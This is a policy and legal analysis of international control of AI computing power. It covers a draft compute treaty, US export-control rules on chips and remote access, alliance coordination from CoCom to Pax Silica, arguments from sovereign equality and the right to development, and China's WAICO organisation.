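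The authors chose 16 because a cluster that small would be slow to reach the training limits. Their arithmetic is correct given their assumptions. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, they take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic, which the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent, both times double to about 15 days and four years.

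A small drafting error leaves out clusters of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, such as two standard servers with eight H100s each. The definition covers clusters "greater than" 16, while the exemption describes those with "less than" 16.

No organisation now receives a register of the world's large computers or decides whether their owners may move them, and it is doubtful that a new one could compile a complete register. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, the treaty would depend on governments searching their own territory honestly, and on whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to expose governments that did not.

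**Production and trade.** Under Article VI, the Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of memory and processors, through testing, packaging and assembly, until their installation in a declared cluster. A factory that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The rules on sales depend on the goods and the buyer:

| Transfer | Rule under Article VI |
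|---|---|
| AI chips, within or between members | Presumption of approval, with tracking |
| Equipment for making AI chips, within or between members | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus |
| AI chips or equipment for making them, to non-members | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them, to non-members | Only with authorisation and tracking |

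The rule on equipment applies inside a single country as well as across borders, so an American toolmaker would need China's agreement to sell an etching machine to TSMC's plant in Arizona. The stated reason is that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a chip factory would still be useful to a country that had left the treaty.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement. The draft's commentary suggests copying the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. But if Taiwan were not a member, Article VI as written would create a presumption against selling it the machines TSMC needs. A side agreement would have to remove that presumption and let inspectors into the factories.

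Article VI also lets the Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year. The cap should allow for replacing old chips and modest growth, but not for stockpiling. No organisation has this power over chips now, and the article does not specify how to divide a global total between producers. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on how to split it between Nvidia's suppliers and Huawei's, which might be harder than agreeing on the total.

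Article VII would allow continuous checks on how chips are used at every declared cluster. The Technical Body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, reruns of declared computations, and devices on the chips, including ones that can switch the chips off remotely. It could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. If it could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to turn the hardware off. Nuclear inspections already routinely use round-the-clock cameras, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 of them, but it cannot order a power station to shut down just because its inspectors are unsure what is happening inside.

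Article XI of the proposed treaty gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another member's complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can find a violation, impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. The procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows the OPCW's council to recommend measures and refer serious cases to the UN. The power to make a state give up AI hardware would be new. There is no appeal to a court.

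### A council of two

The Council's consensus rule appears to cover findings of violation too, and nothing in the draft makes an accused member abstain. China and the United States could therefore each block a finding against itself. The treaty would avoid Wasil's problem of a Russian veto, but the same problem would remain for the two countries that can do the most damage. Each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other, as the draft encourages, but it could not obtain a ruling if the other objected.

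Members outside the Council would have little say. The paper compares the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, and the IAEA also has a General Conference where every member state has a vote. The draft treaty provides for no such assembly. The Council may invite selected countries to its discussions and must hold a review conference every three years, but it can amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The Netherlands and South Korea would put ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix under the authority of a body in which they had no vote.

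The paper defends giving only two governments a vote on the grounds that this reflects who has power over AI, that fewer decision-makers can act faster, and that the Council can admit more members. It also argues that having no treaty would be worse, predicting that a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That may be a good reason to have a treaty, but it does not explain why only two governments should vote. A council with seats for the main producing countries would still be small, and those countries would have more reason to ratify.

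### When algorithms improve

A limit on computing power becomes less effective if developers learn to reach the same capability with less of it. The draft agreement cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same assurance, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall just as fast. After three years, the limit would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, less than a single chip. Inspectors would then have to look for individual machines in offices and homes, which the draft treats as unacceptable.

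Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. A treaty body could lower its thresholds in response to such an invention, but only after learning of it.

The proposed treaty would also restrict research. Article VIII would let the Technical Body prohibit work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. This would give an international organisation authority over what scientists may write, which the paper acknowledges is controversial. The closest American precedent treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979.

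The objection does not defeat the proposal, but it changes what states would have to agree to. A treaty limited to hardware might work for a few years. To last for decades, it would also have to control research, and governments that could accept inspectors in a chip factory might well refuse controls on research.

### What governments have proposed

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a milder plan, a conditional AI safety treaty that would leave chip production alone. Models above a compute threshold would need audits of their safety, their security against theft and the company's governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was too high. However, a network of national bodies is not an international organisation, so unless the treaty gave the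 network legal powers of its own, only the American institute could stop an American company, and only if American law allowed it.

The compute thresholds in such treaty proposals also vary ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. One proposal would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise its threshold. This lends some support to putting thresholds in an annex that members can change easily.

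In September 2026 a group of governments endorsed the idea of a new institution in general terms. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

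The 22 original signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. António Guterres welcomed the appeal, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

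Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports, but the text of the appeal is much more modest. It does not mention chips or computing power, and the institution would "convene" states rather than give them orders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. South Korea and Japan did not sign either, which also matters for a treaty on compute. The Netherlands was the most important signatory among countries with influence over the chip supply chain.

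Some critics think a new institution would be a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Spielkamp would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against hacking. The point about timing is fair, but governments would not learn from national enforcement what other governments were doing with their chips.

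Singapore went a little further than the joint appeal. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly a few days later that states should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", The Irish Times reports, and cited the UN's approach to climate change. A framework convention states general aims, sets up regular meetings and leaves numerical limits to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention set no binding national limits on emissions; those came five years later in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. A convention on AI could start quickly in the same way, perhaps with a duty to report large data centres, but a cap on chip production would need a further agreement.

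Calls for the UN to act on computing power have so far focused more on widening access than on restricting it. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would, among other things, help poorer countries obtain computing power. Belfield mentions a similar French idea, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. An organisation that provided computing power could make safeguards a condition of its help, as the IAEA does with nuclear assistance, but it would have no such leverage over countries that buy their own chips.

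The United States and China, the two countries that would sit on the draft agreement's Executive Council, have taken different positions. At the UN in September, Trump promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a hotline for dangerous incidents, but Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying the United States was "leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times. Like the United States, China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework based on consensus. Fu also attacked the "exclusive small circles" through which the United States and its partners are organising their chip supply chains.

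## The view that chip-producing states should act through national law and coalitions

Supporters of national control point out that it already exists. A state that hosts an essential part of the chip supply chain can stop its companies from selling without a Security Council vote or a ratified treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

They also see an advantage in not needing every country's consent. A Malaysian company that wants Nvidia's chips must meet American conditions whether or not Malaysia agrees with them. If the controls turn out to be misguided, voters and legislatures in the producing countries can change them more easily than they could change the decisions of an international director-general. Malaysians do not have this recourse, however, because they cannot vote in American elections.

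The United States holds this position more firmly than anyone else. In September 2026, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that he would oppose global control of AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times reports. Less than two months later, the American government issued a rule requiring data centres almost anywhere in the world to get an American licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Washington evidently objects to cross-border control of computing power only when others exercise it.

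### How American export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main legal basis for American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", or changes in an item's use or user within a foreign country. The Act applies to foreigners as well as Americans, as long as the item is subject to American jurisdiction. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

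The Act also gives the government a narrower power over what Americans do abroad, even when no American goods are involved. Congress widened this power in December 2022 to cover work relating to specific foreign military, security or intelligence services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations.

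Export controls usually work by requiring a licence, and whether one is needed may depend on the item, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

The bureau can relax or tighten its licensing policy without a change to the Act. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 qualifies, but its newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, does not. The conditions in the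 Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive items others can buy freely. The United States added Huawei in 2019, but listing alone could not stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because those chips were not American goods.

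The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under American export law if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Since advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, the rule can reach practically every advanced chip. The United States tightened it against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In October 2023 it applied the rule to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, so that foundries making their chips needed a licence to deliver them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes.

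The version of the rule for AI chips now applies to every destination. A chip covered by the rule remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review (2026). The United States claims authority on this basis over a Taiwanese-made chip in a Malaysian data centre, though lawyers dispute whether international law allows it.

### From worldwide quotas to rented chips

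In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with generous exceptions for close allies and national quotas for most other countries. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Each customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

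The US AI Diffusion Rule would have let the US government allocate most of the world's AI chips. It was the closest any state has come to the kind of global ceiling that treaty drafters want, and it did not require any other state's signature. It was also easy to abandon. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

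By then another gap was obvious. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in third countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, although the bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. It contains two licence requirements, one based on who uses a data centre and the other on which country the data centre is in.

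The user-based requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Separate sites count as one data centre if they pool their resources over a network. The bureau decides applications case by case. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

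The threshold is less than half the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad.

Foreign data centres themselves have several new duties under the rule:

- A data centre that wants to start providing more than 12 million TPP to such companies must obtain a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips.
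- It must check who owns and controls its customers and be ready to give the results to its chip suppliers. If it cannot or will not, the regulations presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.
- It must look beyond the customer who pays. The requirement also covers computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
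- If it was already over the threshold when the rule appeared, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The location-based requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the buyer's intended use. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and total processing performance (TPP). Holland & Knight describes a separate new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

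The bureau will also monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia without a licence under this rule, even though the same chips would require one in Malaysia. That is hard to reconcile with the stated danger, though American authorities would at least have full powers to inspect the Virginia site.

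### A Malaysian data centre with 1,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre has 1,000 H100s, each rated at 15,824 TPP, and rents 700 of them to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The customer gets about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s. If the data centre rents out 800 instead, the customer gets about 12.7 million TPP and the data centre needs an American licence.

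The US Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, even if the chip never leaves its rack. American export law can therefore apply to an agreement between a Malaysian data-centre owner and a Chinese tenant.

But exporting 700 chips for this rental may still require a licence. Since 2023 a separate rule has required one to export advanced chips "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The bureau now maintains that this rule always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The Shenzhen company would have 70%, so on the bureau's reading, whoever sent the chips to Malaysia needed a licence if they knew of this plan, even though the new threshold does not apply to 700 chips. It is less clear whether they needed one if nobody had planned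 the rental when the chips were exported.

The limit that avoids both problems in this data centre is therefore 500 chips. The 50% test is the stricter one for any site with fewer than about 1,516 H100s. In a data centre with 10,000 of them, the new threshold is much stricter, since the Chinese company could rent only about 758, less than 8%.

The bureau's reading of the 2023 rule surprised many companies because it implies that some past rentals were illegal. The bureau has told violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. Nvidia seems to have set the same limit for its own sales. It has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers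 Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relays a CNBC report.

The Malaysian data centre's supplier will need a licence to sell it another 1,000 chips, even if the data centre serves only Malaysian customers. An American-owned competitor nearby could import the same chips without that licence if the supplier reported them each month. The system favours American cloud companies, and governments in the region are bound to notice.

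### Whether the Act covers computing as a service

The weak point in American law is that the Act controls items and not the services that data centres sell. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It also said that a cloud provider need not ask about its customers' nationality. The only relevant limit was on Americans who knew that their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The bureau restated this position in 2014.

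Members of Congress seem to have understood the law the same way. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bureau had lobbied for the bill. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed new authority, and finds it unclear whether the present Act supports every part of the November rule.

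The bureau can reasonably defend much of the rule. Formally, it controls the supply of chips and asks what the buyer will do with them, a long-standing practice in export law for goods that could help make weapons. Congress also plainly gave it power over in-country transfers, and the Malaysian data centre arguably makes such a transfer when it takes on a large Chinese customer. A later Congress considered a bill on the subject, but this does not prove the earlier law was too narrow, since legislators often clarify powers that an agency already has.

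The 90-day deadline is much harder to defend. A data centre that keeps serving an existing customer is not exporting or re-exporting anything, and does not obviously change how anything is used. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. This may matter less in practice, because the threatened penalty is the loss of future chips. The bureau can refuse licences for those chips, and can notify individual suppliers that they need one, without showing that it has the authority to regulate cloud services.

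The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would remove most of the doubt. It would add "remote access" by a foreign person to the activities that the government may control, license and punish, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition depends on whether the user and the chip are in different places, so it could also cover Chinese customers of data centres in Virginia. The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

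Until then a court might have to decide, but getting the question before one would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A company could still sue on the ground that the bureau had clearly exceeded its powers, or raise the point in its defence if the government tried to punish it. But few suppliers would want to sue an agency that decides their licence applications. The way the rule was made does not support the argument from accountability either. The bureau announced in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and the public could comment only after it had been issued.

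### From CoCom to Pax Silica

The United States still needs allies to enforce its export controls. It can claim authority over a foreign machine with American parts, but Dutch and Japanese customs officers have to stop the machine at the port. Producing countries have coordinated export controls since the Cold War, almost always without a treaty.

Western governments created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, had 17 members by the end and agreed its lists of controlled goods unanimously. The lists had no legal force, so each government had to write them into national law. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from Kongsberg of Norway. CoCom could not punish anyone,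 but a Japanese court convicted two of Toshiba Machine's managers under Japanese law, and in 1988 the US Congress barred products from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales. It is not legally binding, and unlike CoCom it gives members no veto over each other's exports. Russia is a member, while China and Taiwan are not. Because the lists change only by consensus, Russia has been able to block most significant additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, while chip technology has advanced quickly.

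Several members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, and in September 2023 it introduced licences for the company's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. In September 2024 it extended its licensing to two older models over which the United States had by then claimed jurisdiction. These laws bind companies, but no treaty prevents either government from repealing them.

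The European Union comes closest to a binding multilateral system. Its dual-use regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, and in November 2025 the EU added controls that the Wassenaar members had not been able to adopt, covering quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. National authorities still decide on individual licences, so the Dutch government remains responsible for ASML's export licences.

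The United States also uses its own rules to encourage allies to write their own. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment, while exempting shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not South Korea. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress has considered attaching to its annual defence legislation, would press foreign toolmakers harder. They would have to follow restrictions like the American ones or face wider American controls, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the bill.

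Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the newest coalition. It aims to make its members' AI and chip supply chains, from minerals to data centres, less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration; the Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign then. A further declaration followed in November 2026. Governments make a treaty only if they intend to be legally bound, and they generally use declarations for political commitments. A member that licensed exports of chipmaking tools to China might anger Washington, but departing from such a declaration would not breach international law.

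All these arrangements depend on the members having something that others cannot get elsewhere. The former congressman writing in Townhall voted in 1998 to put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and now regrets it because foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls, so the controls cannot explain all of that growth. Satellites were also easier to replace, because European companies already knew how to build them, whereas nobody outside the Netherlands sells an EUV machine.

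## The view that restricting compute violates sovereign equality and the right to development

Most countries make no AI chips and belong to none of the coalitions that decide who may buy them. Many of their governments object that a few states are rationing a technology everyone else will need in order to develop.

China makes this case most forcefully. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market. He accused a handful of major powers of pursuing "digital hegemony", The Irish Times reports. That July, President Xi Jinping had criticised restrictions on advanced chip exports, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China has an obvious interest in this argument because it is the main target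 of the restrictions.

Developing countries have tended to ask for access without alleging a breach of law. When the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It called for fair access to AI and for governance based on sovereignty, fairness and transparency, Xinhua reports. An Iranian diplomat was blunter at a meeting in Beijing in November 2026, demanding affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and warning that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

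Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, turns the complaint into a legal argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026).

### Classification without consent

Kumar's main example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which let 18 American allies buy chips freely but limited most other countries to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls with American standards. Kumar objects that the United States put most of the world's population in this middle group without negotiating with anyone. Foreign governments could submit comments, but they had no real chance to contest whether the United States should rank them. They also had no right to an explanation and no international tribunal to appeal to.

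Kumar accepts that the controls may serve legitimate security interests and objects mainly to how the United States decides on them. The remedy would be to give public reasons for each classification, let the affected states help set the criteria, and allow some form of review. This objection is much more modest than the claim that no outside authority may restrict a country's compute. A limit that Malaysia had helped write and could challenge would meet Kumar's demands, even if Malaysia ended up with no more chips than before.

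Such classification continued after the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. The American government put Brazil and Indonesia on the November 2026 rule's list of five countries, and no international body can remove them.

### What the Charter and the 1986 Declaration require

Kumar relies first on Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, under which the UN is based on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter is a treaty, so this principle binds all 193 members. But it gives states equal legal status without entitling them to equal wealth or influence, and the Charter itself gives five members a veto in the Security Council.

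Sovereign equality on its own probably helps exporting states more than importing ones. It lets the Netherlands decide which goods leave the country, and a state that wants an ASML machine cannot overrule that decision. Kumar concedes that states may generally control exports from their own territory, with only modest limits under international law. China relied on the same right when it banned gallium exports to the United States.

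The International Court of Justice considered a similar complaint in 1986. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a full trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but it found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A country that cannot buy chips therefore needs a specific promise to rely on, which trade agreements may or may not contain.

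The equality argument is stronger against rules that apply inside other countries. When the United States requires a Malaysian-owned data centre to get a licence before renting chips to a Chinese company, it is regulating business in Malaysia. It also goes beyond refusing to sell when it threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, because it is pressing those governments to change their own policies. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The International Court of Justice has treated parts of that declaration as evidence of customary law, but governments have never agreed on where hard bargaining becomes unlawful coercion, and the court's Nicaragua judgment suggests that the threshold is high.

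Kumar's other source is the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1986 by 146 votes to one (the United States), with eight abstentions. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in ensuring development and removing obstacles to it, and a chip quota can easily be described as an obstacle. However, as a General Assembly resolution, the declaration creates no legal duty by itself. It also gives the right to "every human person and all peoples", whereas Kumar invokes it mainly on behalf of states.

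Kumar tries to fill this gap by also deriving the right from sovereign equality, since equal states may choose their own economic policies. This does not quite work, because Brazil's right to choose an economic policy built on AI does not oblige anyone to sell it the chips.

Some treaties make the right to development binding, but not on the United States. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights binds only the African states that have joined the Charter. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft covenant on the right to development, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

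Supporters of this view might have a stronger argument under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are parties, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has never ratified it. Even the parties promise only to take steps towards fulfilling the right, partly through international cooperation, and that promise is hard to read as a duty to export a particular machine.

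### The nuclear comparison

Kumar compares the chip tiers to the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. Defenders of export controls can use the same comparison, because it shows that international law tolerates very unequal duties. But states accepted their duties under the NPT, while nobody outside the United States agreed to the chip tiers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they never took on its duties. Members without nuclear weapons also got something in return, including recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

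Consent matters less when a state is only refusing to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer precedent for this than the NPT, because its members agree among themselves on what they will export and to whom, and the buyers have no vote. Developing countries have complained about this for decades, and the group still operates. Those countries could cite Article IV of the NPT, in which the parties undertake to facilitate exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology, but buyers of AI chips have no equivalent provision.

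### Any replacement would also sort countries

Kumar raises a difficulty that most critics of the American system do not address. Even a fairer system, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would divide countries into those that qualify for chips and those that do not. The technologically advanced states would also have the most say over which criteria counted as principled. The IAEA has a similar flaw, since states without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive inspections while the nuclear powers' arsenals are exempt.

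Kumar replies that shared governance that includes the affected states is still better than none, and cites the change from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has more members and publishes its lists. The example is not very encouraging, because most developing countries are outside Wassenaar. Each member also still decides on its own exports, so a buyer who is refused has nowhere to appeal.

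A better reply might be that some ways of sorting countries are fairer than others. Under the NPT, a state counts as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and no government can change that now. The top tier of the Diffusion Rule consisted of close American allies. If a rule instead gave chips to any country that declared its large data centres and admitted inspectors, a country could qualify by changing its behaviour. Haydn Belfield's proposed chip agreement works roughly like this. But a government that rejected inspectors on grounds of sovereignty would still go without chips, and Kumar's argument does not settle whether that would be unjust.

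### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is promoting this position through a new institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping presented it as a response to calls from the Global South, and António Guterres told the launch event that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

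The original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). There are now 38 signatories.

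Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and later endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. They evidently do not think that joining WAICO rules out international oversight of AI.

The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out WAICO's purposes, which are to make human-centred AI available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the divide in access, and deal with risks jointly. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and says it may match supply and demand among members, build their skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, promote global governance in line with the UN's efforts, and cooperate with other organisations. Fu Cong's remarks at the Security Council two months later used much the same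 wording about coordinating strategies and standards.

None of these functions lets WAICO inspect a data centre, license a chip sale or punish a member, and none obliges members to supply each other. A Kenyan university could use the matching platform to look for computing power, but it could not demand chips from Huawei. The United States has not joined, so WAICO's decisions on export restrictions would not bind it. WAICO's limit to civilian AI also makes US chip controls harder for it to address, because the United States defends them largely on military grounds.

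Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University argues for a much stronger organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing. It would have binding safety standards, compliance monitoring, a technology-transfer fund and a jointly run pool of computing power. States would start with a general convention and add obligations in later protocols. The pool would do more for countries without chips than anything in Article 3, but members of the organisation would have to accept the kind of outside supervision that the strict version of the sovereignty argument rejects.

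Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because WAICO's listed functions are about coordinating, promoting and sharing. The Council, its decision-making body, can set up subsidiary bodies, but it could hardly give them powers that WAICO lacks.

The voting rules fit sovereign equality better. Every member takes part in the Council, which elects a chairperson. The only other organ is a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. No member has a veto, so the others could outvote China.

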